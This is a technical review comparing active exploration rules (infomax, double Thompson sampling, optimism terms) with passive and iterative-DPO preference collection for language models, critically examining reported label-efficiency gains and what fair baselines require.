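# Active exploration versus passive on-policy preference collection for language models: the experimental evidence

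## Passive and exploratory collection, and how they are compared

Developers use preference labels to turn a language model that only predicts text into one that answers people well. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or an AI system judged better. Labels from people are slow and expensive to collect, so the choice of pairs matters. In passive collection, developers sample two responses from the model and have them labelled, whatever they are. In active exploration, they choose or generate responses so that the labels reduce uncertainty or test answers that might be better.

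Studies disagree about how much exploration reduces the number of labels needed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), both mainly from Google DeepMind, report tenfold reductions. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no advantage over picking pairs at random. The studies measured gains against different baselines and with different metrics, so their results conflict less directly than they appear to.

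### From labels to a trained model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text from the internet, not to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions better. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Labellers then ranked responses the model had generated, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning here a distribution over responses to a prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

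People often find it easier to compare than to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing and simulated-robot agents from human judgements, and found comparisons easier to give in some domains and equally useful for learning. But a comparison yields a single bit, and learning from it requires an assumption about how that bit arises. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and ties the scores to choices:

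$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward of $y_1$ is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards.

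A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns by making the observed labels as probable as it can under this formula. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ the winning response in a pair, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set.

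Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They began with the usual aim of the reinforcement-learning stage, which is high reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the model after supervised fine-tuning). The best policy under that aim multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. What remains is an implicit reward, $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt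 $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference policy gives to the same response. The DPO loss puts $h_\theta$ in the place of the reward model's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient of this loss is one reason the choice of pairs to label matters. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards assigned to the opposite verdict. If they gave the winner a 98% chance of being preferred, the pair has a weight of 0.02; if they gave it a 50% chance, the weight is 0.5. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly with high confidence therefore cost as much to label as uncertain pairs but change the model far less.

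### Offline, passive and exploratory collection

In offline collection, all the pairs come from the starting model before preference training begins. This is the basic procedure for DPO, although Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would often rather reuse a public dataset than gather their own.

Passive on-policy collection samples response pairs from the current policy without favouring informative ones. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method by Guo and colleagues that samples two responses from the current model at each training iteration and uses another language model to judge which is better. Iterative DPO also samples from the current model, but in larger rounds, and often trains on the best and worst of several responses.

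Exploratory on-policy collection also gets its responses from the current policy, but it either uses a rule to pick the pair from a larger pool or changes training to alter what the policy generates.

Moving from offline to passive collection changes where the responses come from, while moving from passive to exploratory collection changes which responses get labels. Only the second comparison measures exploration. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the first change by comparing two arms that used the same loss but took responses from different sources. On four public datasets, the on-policy arm reached a higher peak win rate, though its lead was smaller on two of them. It used no exploration rule and no new human labels, since a preference model fitted to the existing dataset judged the new responses.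 When a method that explores on-policy beats an offline baseline, much of its lead may therefore come from on-policy sampling.

Asghari and colleagues ran arms that make the separation possible. In their online arm, the current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and two are picked at random for labelling. The exploring arm uses an uncertainty rule to pick the two instead, so the gap between the two arms' curves is a nearly pure measure of the effect of exploration. The exploring arm's reward model also has a larger output network, but this brought no improvement when the researchers tried it in the other arms. Their tenfold figure, however, compares the exploring arm with the offline arm, so it includes the effects of both online collection and exploration.

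The 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues omits the first step. They updated only the reward model, and the same fixed language model wrote the responses for the passive arm and the exploring arms.

### Three families of exploration rule

Infomax aims to select the pair with the most epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that exists because data is limited and that more labels could remove. It usually estimates this with an ensemble of reward models that start from different random weights and are all fitted to the labels so far. Each member $z$ gives a Bradley-Terry probability $P_z$ for a pair, and infomax picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most, $\arg\max_{y,y'} \mathrm{Var}_z[P_z(y \succ y' \mid x)]$. If every member puts a pair at 50%, raters are probably split and one more label will not settle it, so a probability near 50% is not enough reason to request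 a label. Christiano and colleagues used a rule of this type in 2017 and reported that it impaired performance in some tasks.

Thompson sampling (1933) draws one hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the ensemble and compares the responses they rank first, redrawing the second function if both choose the same one. A response is therefore tested about as often as reward functions in the ensemble rank it first. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this rule for live users, who should see two good answers. For paid annotators, they choose the first response this way but pick as the second the response whose comparison with the first has the highest variance.

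Exploration can also come from an optimism term added to the training objective, which requires neither an ensemble nor selection from a pool. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Exploring Language Models* that samples from an ordinary reward-maximising policy cluster around local optima. In its simplest form, their method adds $\alpha \max_y r(x,y)$ to the objective for fitting the reward, where $\alpha$ sets the term's strength. Among reward functions that fit the labels equally well, training then favours the one with the highest maximum reward. Labelling the response with that reward tests whether the response deserves it. In DPO, the term becomes an extra loss, $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which penalises the policy for assigning high probability to the reference model's typical responses and so shifts some probability to less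 typical ones.

### One prompt, four candidates

Suppose the policy generates four responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" A and B are sound explanations, C contains an error, and D drifts off topic. Three reward models score them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
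| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Passive collection is equally likely to select any of the six possible pairs. Best-and-worst sampling on the mean score selects A and C, a pair whose outcome all three models predict with some confidence.

Infomax selects C and D because the models' predictions vary most for that pair. Their estimated probabilities that C beats D are 12%, 88% and 27%, a variance of 0.163, compared with 0.071 for A and B and at most 0.021 for any other pair. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because models 1 and 3 rank A first and model 2 ranks B first. Liu and colleagues' annotator rule also selects A and B, whichever it draws first.

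As Dwaracherla and colleagues point out, infomax can use labels to learn which of two poor answers is worse, as it does here with C and D. How much this wastes depends on how well the reward model generalizes from those labels. All responses share the model's parameters, so a label on C and D may still improve the scores of better answers to other prompts.

An optimism term would change the policy rather than use this table, so the next samples might include a fifth response that the policy had rarely written before, such as an explanation by analogy.

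### Two yardsticks

Most of these experiments report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. Plotting the win rate against the number of labels gives a learning curve for each method. The win-rate gain is the vertical distance between two curves at a given number of labels. The label-efficiency gain is the number of labels the baseline needs to reach a given win rate, divided by the number the exploring method needs.

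Win-rate gain and label-efficiency gain can give very different impressions of the same result. If a passive method reaches a 70% win rate with 10,000 labels and an exploring method reaches 72% with the same number, the win-rate gain is two points. The label-efficiency gain depends on how fast the passive method improves with more labels. If its win rate rises four points with every doubling of labels, it reaches 72% at about 14,000 labels, and the label-efficiency gain is 1.4. At one point per doubling, it needs 40,000 labels and the gain is 4. At half a point per doubling, it needs 160,000 and the gain is 16. In general, if the exploring method leads by $g$ points and the passive curve rises $s$ points per doubling, the label-efficiency gain is $2^{g/s}$.

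Measurement error grows in the same way. A win rate near 70%, measured with yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 prompts, has a standard error of about 1.4 points. On the flattest of these curves, a one-point error in the gap changes the multiple from 16 to either 4 or 64. Both DeepMind studies reduce this noise by averaging the judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts, but this does not reduce variation between training runs.

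Learning curves also tend to flatten as they rise. Asghari and colleagues fit theirs with $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ were 0.1, for illustration, going from 70% to 72% would take about twice as many labels, and going from 90% to 92% would take about nine times as many. A label multiple therefore means little without the win rate at which it was measured. If the baseline levels off below the win rate that the exploring method reaches, no finite multiple exists at that win rate.

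### What a fair comparison holds equal

Before a gap between two curves counts as an effect of exploration, both methods need the same allowance of several things.

- Labels, with every kind of training signal in the count. The method of Liu and colleagues also trains its policy on verdicts from its own reward ensemble. These cost no annotator time, but a plain passive baseline does not have them.
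- Generated responses. An exploring method may choose its pair from 16 candidates, or from 100 in the 2024 study. If the policy also learns from the unlabelled candidates, a baseline that generates only two is short of training material as well as of choice.
- Updates, meaning the same starting model, loss and amount of optimisation. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, because a method that had simply moved further could look better or worse for that reason alone.
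- Tuning effort. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline arm and used one fixed set for the on-policy arm, so tuning cannot explain the on-policy lead. Asghari and colleagues developed all their arms by trial and error, and a reader cannot tell how much effort went into each.
- The judge. One judge should score both methods, and preferably a different one from the judge that supplied the training labels, since a policy can learn a judge's quirks. In both DeepMind studies a single preference simulator, a large reward model standing in for human raters, did both jobs.

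Oh and colleagues fixed the prompt pool, the starting policy, the generation procedure and the budgets for labels and optimisation, and varied only the selection rule and the judge. Their random control draws pairs uniformly from the pool of on-policy candidates. They also ran seven standard benchmarks on the trained models to catch cases where the win rate rises but general ability falls.

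## The passive baseline: iterative DPO with best-and-worst sampling

An exploration method has to beat what a competent developer would do without it. For models trained with DPO, that is usually iterative DPO, which trains on new samples from the current policy in each round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* and reported that it clearly outperformed offline DPO. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe, with code and data, in *RLHF Workflow*. The recipe forms training pairs by best-and-worst sampling, which means drawing $n$ responses to a prompt, scoring them all, and keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

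### One round, step by step

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on instruction data to get a starting policy. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets. Each round then had four steps.

1. The current policy writes $n$ responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half of them at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The higher temperature gives more varied text.
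2. The reward model scores every response.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner of a training pair and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The other responses play no further part, and a prompt drops out if its best and worst responses are identical.
4. DPO trains the policy for two passes through the data. Training continues from the previous round's model, but the starting policy remains the reference.

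Training ran for three rounds on a total of 60,000 prompts. The paper gives the number of responses per prompt, $n$, as 8 in one place and 16 in another, so the policy generated either 480,000 or 960,000 responses to produce at most 60,000 pairs.

The reward model's ranking provides the preference labels for these pairs, without human annotation, and the reward model stays the same from round to round. The loop therefore adds no information about human preferences beyond what the public datasets contained.

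The researchers tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
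| Iterative DPO, length penalty in the scores | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Iterative DPO led offline DPO by about 9 points on AlpacaEval and 7 on Arena-Hard, but the lead depended on the reward model. With UltraRM-13B, a public model whose scores favour long answers more strongly, the lead vanished on AlpacaEval and shrank to 2 points on Arena-Hard. Adding a small length penalty raised the score by 7 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 7 on the other. These changes to the reward scoring affected the baseline's results about as much as switching from offline to iterative training did. An active exploration method can therefore look good merely because its baseline uses a poor reward model.

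### What on-policy sampling adds by itself

Unlike ordinary offline DPO, the recipe samples responses from the current policy and uses a rule to select each pair. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made only the first change in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged them. Human raters preferred the on-policy model to an offline DPO model in 64% of cases on summarization, 59% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. They preferred the offline model in 8%, 20% and 4%, respectively, and the rest were ties.

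These margins overstate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the offline model learned from human labels in an existing dataset, while the on-policy model learned from fresh verdicts by PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller annotators on the summarization task, the on-policy model's win rate over the offline one, as judged by Gemini Pro, fell from 82% to 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. All three on-policy versions trained on their own samples, so label quality decided whether they beat the offline model. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained on labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS still had a 59% win rate over offline DPO.

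The number of labels also differed. On summarization, the on-policy model overtook the offline one only after about 4,000 steps, which at 128 pairs per step required more than 500,000 AI labels. The experiment therefore supports on-policy sampling where labels are nearly free, but it does not estimate how many human labels the method would save.

Tang and colleagues also found that the on-policy arm performed better, but both of their arms learned from the same labeller's preferences. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled each public dataset and later judged the trained policies. The offline arm trained directly on the new labels, while the on-policy arm used a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on them.

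They then asked whether the on-policy arm had simply seen more useful responses. They saved every pair it had generated, with its verdict, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on the result. On most of the datasets this was little better than ordinary offline training, though on one, drawn from Chatbot Arena, it came close to the on-policy arm. Offline training on pairs written by the finished on-policy model did not help either, even though those responses were much better. A pair seems to be most useful when the policy that trains on it would still write something similar. Light shuffling did no harm, so responses from a slightly older policy are good enough. The gap between on-policy and offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters.

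A more recent experiment confirms the advantage on a stronger model, with best-and-worst pairs in every arm. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and one fixed reward model, and varied how often the model that generated responses received the latest weights.

| Generating model updated | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
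|---|---|---|
| (before any training) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Updating the generating model at every step added 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard, without any estimate of uncertainty. Updating also helped in mathematics, where a program rather than a reward model checked the answers. Accuracy on the Math500 problem set was 53.7% offline and 58.9% with an update every 100 steps, and more frequent updates did not raise it further. Since samples from a slightly outdated model work almost as well as samples from the current one, a developer can collect labels in batches, as any project with human annotators must.

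Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) identifies the separate preference model in iterative training as a key factor, and proposes an offline method that learns from such a model. But the preference model can't be the whole explanation, because a preference model also labeled the shuffled data of Tang and colleagues, and the offline arm of Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model as the other arms, yet both did worse than on-policy training.

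On-policy sampling does not always win, either. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a DPO variant that learns from a weak annotator model and, on Qwen2.5-3B, does better with offline data than with on-policy data. The paper attributes this to offline responses being closer to those the annotator was trained on, which fits the failures Guo and colleagues saw with small annotators. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the kind of pairs DPO needs changes during training. Still, the evidence is strong that on-policy sampling gives a large gain for an 8-billion-parameter chat model with a good reward model.

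### Why best-and-worst sampling is only partly passive

Unlike passive collection, best-and-worst sampling selects its pairs by a rule, which Dong and colleagues call a heuristic for exploration. In their theory, one policy gives the best answers it can based on the data so far, while a second generates responses whose quality is most uncertain given that data, without moving too far from the first policy. They can compute this uncertainty exactly only when the reward is a linear function of known features. For a language model, they instead use the best and worst of eight samples, reasoning that this makes the two policies as different as possible.

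The pair of responses with the largest difference in predicted reward is not necessarily the pair whose difference is most uncertain. Suppose the rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. Two random responses then differ by 1.1 points on average, and the best and worst of eight by 2.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring response with a probability of about 76% at the smaller gap and 94% at the larger one. If the reward model is roughly right, a label on the best-and-worst pair will usually match its prediction and add little information. Selection is also limited to responses the policy already generates, so a response that appears once in a thousand samples will rarely be among the eight.

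The policy may still learn a good deal from such a pair, even if the pair adds nothing to the reward model. DPO gives a pair little weight only when the policy's implicit rewards predict the verdict, and Tang and colleagues found that their policies' implicit rewards predicted verdicts on the policies' own samples no better than chance.

Widening the gap between winner and loser helps only up to a point. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raised $n$ from 5 to 200 on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and AlpacaEval results fluctuated or fell as $n$ grew. The paper then drew 200 responses per prompt and trained on pairs from chosen points in the distribution of scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser two below it gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than training on the best and worst responses. The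 same winner with a loser one standard deviation above the mean gave only 34.6%. The paper recommends taking the winner from all $n$ samples but the loser from only five, which avoids losers with extremely low scores.

Their results complicate tests of exploration, because choosing pairs by predicted score alone changed the win rate by more than 13 points. A rule that selects pairs by uncertainty will usually change the average score gap within pairs too, so the win rate could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how informative the pairs are.

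Best-and-worst sampling also takes more judgements than its number of training pairs suggests.

| Per prompt | $n=2$ | $n=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs produced | 1 | 1 |
| Scores from a reward model | 2 | 8 |
| Comparisons needed to find best and worst | 1 | 10 |
| Comparisons if the judge sees every pair | 1 | 28 |

In the ten comparisons, a judge first compares the eight responses in four pairs, then uses three comparisons to find the best of the four winners and three to find the worst of the four losers. This count assumes that the judge is consistent, and real annotators would need to repeat some comparisons. For 20,000 prompts, labeling one random pair per prompt requires 20,000 human judgments, while finding the best and worst of eight responses requires at least 200,000.

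Developers avoid that expense by having a reward model score the responses, but this takes computation, and the reward model itself needs labels for training. A person can also label the pair after the reward model has picked it. Only one human label per prompt then counts towards the budget, although the reward model made eight judgements to choose the pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites the cost of frequent calls to a judge as a drawback of online methods, and uses a cheaper compromise in which the policy generates one batch of responses before training begins.

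### Three baselines, from weakest to strongest

Experiments on exploration use offline training, random on-policy pairs or best-and-worst pairs as their baseline. It is not always clear from the baseline's name which one was used. Guo and colleagues use "online DPO" for DPO with two random samples per prompt, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for DPO with best-and-worst sampling.

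| Baseline | Source of responses | What a lead over it may include |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | Fixed before training | On-policy sampling, new labels, a different score gap, exploration |
| Two random on-policy samples | Current policy | A different score gap, exploration |
| Best and worst of $n$ | Current policy, filtered by a reward model | Exploration, or a better choice of score gap |

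Offline training is usually the weakest of the three, so a lead over it is weak evidence that exploration helps. In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, a new method that reached 70% on AlpacaEval would have beaten offline DPO by 17 points but lost to ordinary iterative DPO by 13. Label-efficiency gains measured against offline training are even less reliable. In the summarization experiment by Guo and colleagues, the offline model's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps as it overfitted its dataset. We can't calculate how many times more labels offline training would need to match a win rate above that model's peak, because it never reached one.

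The order of the other two is less certain, since none of these studies compared random pairs with best-and-worst pairs with all else equal. The closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who obtained 34.6% with pairs one standard deviation apart, which is close to the average gap between random samples, and about 45% with best-and-worst pairs. But both responses in the narrower pair were well above average, so it was not a typical random pair. The order could also reverse with a poor reward model or a very large $n$.

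Each on-policy baseline suits a different question. A random pair from the same pool of candidates is the cleanest control for testing whether an uncertainty rule selects better pairs, and Asghari and colleagues used this control on Google's Gemma model. Developers deciding whether to switch methods need a comparison with best-and-worst sampling that uses a good reward model and a sensible $n$, tuned as carefully as the new method. The experiments on Self-Exploring Language Models by Zhang, Yu and colleagues come closer to this comparison because they include a tuned iterative DPO baseline.

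## Double Thompson sampling on a fixed Gemini Nano (2024)

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested exploration on Gemini Nano, the smallest model in Google's first Gemini family. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a reward model on the preference labels. They say their results are the first to show a substantial benefit from active exploration in tuning large language models.

### The set-up

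Each round of collection had four steps.

1. The researchers drew 32 prompts at random from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset.
2. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of them. The passive arm needed only two samples.
3. A preference simulator labelled the 32 pairs.
4. The labels went into a buffer that held the latest 3,200, and the reward model trained on random batches from that buffer.

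The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units each. Its input was Nano's last-layer embedding of the prompt and response, which is the list of numbers Nano computes from them before predicting the next token.

To test an arm, the researchers had Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 held-out prompts and, for each prompt, kept the response that the arm's reward model scored highest. The simulator then gave the probability that a rater would prefer this response to a single ordinary sample from Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the published curves average five runs with different random seeds.

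The experiment picks the best of 100 candidate responses instead of using reinforcement learning. Having more candidates gives the reward model more influence over the output. Using fewer keeps the output closer to ordinary Nano text, much as a stronger penalty would in reinforcement learning. The researchers preferred this method because it takes less computation than policy training and needs less careful tuning.

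### The simulated rater

The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Nano, and trained on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. On held-out comparisons, it matched the human choice 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. Both figures are higher than those Anthropic had published for its largest models on this data. Human raters disagree, so no simulator could reach 100%.

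The simulator labels a pair by scoring both responses and picking the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. If it labels the same pair twice, the two labels agree with an average probability of about 0.62 (standard deviation 0.14). When one response wins with probability $p$, the chance of agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 0.62 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.75, with the lower-scoring response winning about one time in four. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare this variation to labels from a pool of raters with different tastes.

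The simulator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward model assumes the same formula. Human choices need not fit it so well.

### Four selection rules

Passive collection samples one response from Nano and then samples again until it gets a different one.

Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model $r$ and no estimate of uncertainty. It gives candidate $y_n$ the probability

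$$q_n = \frac{e^{r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{100} e^{r(x,y_m)/\tau}}$$

and draws two different candidates with these probabilities. At a very high temperature $\tau$ all candidates become equally likely, which reproduces passive collection. Near zero, the rule picks the two highest-scoring candidates. The researchers tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that low ones worked best, so their Boltzmann arm mostly compared responses from the top of the pool. A variant that always included the top-scoring response did no better.

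The infomax arm used an ensemble of ten reward models. For each of the 4,950 pairs of candidates, it computed the variance of the preference probability over 30 random draws from the ensemble, then sent the pair with the highest variance for labelling.

The double Thompson sampling arm used an ensemble of the same design and compared the candidates that two randomly drawn members ranked highest. If both members ranked the same candidate highest, it redrew the second member up to 30 times. If the candidates still matched, it used a random one from the pool instead.

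The fallback matters once the ensemble has learned a lot. If nine of the ten members rank the same response highest and the first draw picks it, 30 redraws will find the tenth member about 96% of the time. If all ten rank the same response highest, it is paired with a random response for labelling, and the two may differ widely in quality.

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) introduced the rule for finding the best of a fixed set of options through repeated comparisons. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the original also uses confidence bounds to eliminate options that are unlikely to win, a step the version for language models omits. The language model version has new candidates for each prompt, so the ensemble has to estimate their quality from labels on other responses.

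### Checking the ensemble's uncertainty

During training, a penalty pulls each of the ten networks back towards its own random starting weights, which keeps their predictions from becoming too similar. In trials with double Thompson sampling, performance improved with ensemble size up to about ten networks, and only marginally beyond that.

Disagreement between the networks is useful only if it reflects uncertainty that more labels could resolve. Accuracy on single comparisons cannot show whether it does. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with an unknown chance of landing heads, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone who predicts 50% for every toss, whatever the earlier results, gives the right probability for any single toss considered alone. But they would put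 the probability of ten heads in a row from one coin at 1 in 1,024. The correct figure is 1 in 11, because the first few heads suggest that the coin favours heads.

The difference appears only in joint predictions, which give the probability of several outcomes together. For labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$, a single network multiplies its separate probabilities. An ensemble multiplies the probabilities within each member and then averages the products, $\frac{1}{10}\sum_z \prod_i P_z(c_i)$, so one label can change the prediction for another.

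Randomly chosen inputs are rarely related closely enough to show whether a model captures how their outcomes are linked. Osband and colleagues therefore pick two inputs at random and draw a batch of, for example, ten from that pair, with repeats. They use two inputs because a model that wrongly treats all outcomes as linked can score perfectly on a single input. They call this method dyadic sampling and describe it as a heuristic, noting that someone could design a model that does well on it but badly on larger sets of inputs.

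Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this check on reward models trained with 40,000 labels. The single network and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble did much better on the joint measure. The researchers call this a sanity check, which seems right, because a single network treats repeated labels on the same pair as independent and so was bound to do poorly. The ensemble's advantage shows that disagreement among its members carries information, but it doesn't show that the ensemble can find the most informative of 4,950 pairs.

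Ten networks predicted individual labels about as well as one, so better prediction cannot explain why the ensemble arms won. Widening the single network from 128 units to as many as 2,048 also helped little.

### Results

Double Thompson sampling finished with the highest win rate, and all the active rules did better than passive collection. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that used no uncertainty estimate. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive collection reached with 30,000.

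The researchers followed one test prompt to show how uncertainty estimates help. The simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but the Boltzmann arm's reward model ended up favouring the second. The double Thompson sampling arm also favoured the second at times, but its confidence interval always included the possibility that the first was better, and it ended up favouring the first. Because the researchers chose a single prompt, the example doesn't show how often this happens.

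The tenfold figure depends on a passive curve that had begun to level off. All the curves flattened during the experiment, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models. The limited buffer size may also have contributed. At 30,000 labels, the passive arm was training on only the newest 11% of them, because each new batch replaced an old one. Double Thompson sampling reached the same win rate with about 3,000 labels, when its buffer still held every label it had collected. The passive arm's discarded labels still had some influence through the weights carried over between rounds, but an arm that kept all its labels might have reached that win rate sooner, making the advantage less than tenfold. The researchers report no run with a larger buffer.

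They also suggest that the advantage grows with the amount of feedback, perhaps to several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, and that this could bring superhuman creativity decades sooner. The experiment gives little support for this. The ratio of labels the passive baseline needs to labels active exploration needs also grows as the baseline nears its performance ceiling, so its growth may reflect the methods' ceilings more than exploration. The labels also could not make creative responses more common, because Nano itself never changed.

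### Why infomax fell behind

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it requests labels for poor responses as readily as for good ones. This fits their measure of success, since a system that picks the best of 100 responses does no worse if it misjudges which of two poor ones is worse. It would also explain when infomax fell behind, because almost any informative label helps an untrained reward model, while later the useful labels are those that separate the leading candidates, where double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels.

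The researchers could have tested this explanation by measuring each reward model's accuracy separately on strong and weak responses, but they did not. Noise may also have contributed. Infomax picks the pair with the largest of 4,950 variances, each estimated from ten networks, so it will tend to pick pairs whose uncertainty the ensemble overestimates. The result is therefore weak evidence against infomax in general, and Asghari and colleagues chose a rule of that type for their 2026 follow-up, in which the policy also learns.

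### What the passive arm represents

The 2024 study tested Nano combined with a reward model that picks the best of 100 responses. The passive arm was closer to offline collection than to iterative DPO, because it collected labels on ordinary Nano responses, which are worse on average than the ones the combined system gives. In iterative DPO, the responses sent for labelling improve along with the policy, and the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues show how much that can help.

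Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature is a better stand-in for updated on-policy collection. It selects top-scoring responses for labeling, like those the tested system gives, and uses no uncertainty estimate. Its gain over passive collection therefore probably includes much of what on-policy sampling would provide. The further gain from double Thompson sampling is a better measure of what uncertainty estimates add. Dwaracherla and colleagues call that further gain dramatic, but their tenfold figure compares double Thompson sampling with passive collection, so it includes both gains.

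Liu and colleagues raise two further objections. Because all responses come from a fixed model, the labels may not cover the responses that a better policy would give. The study also scored only the final system, although double Thompson sampling is better suited to live services. Another rule might therefore have done even better, but this does not undermine the lead over passive collection.

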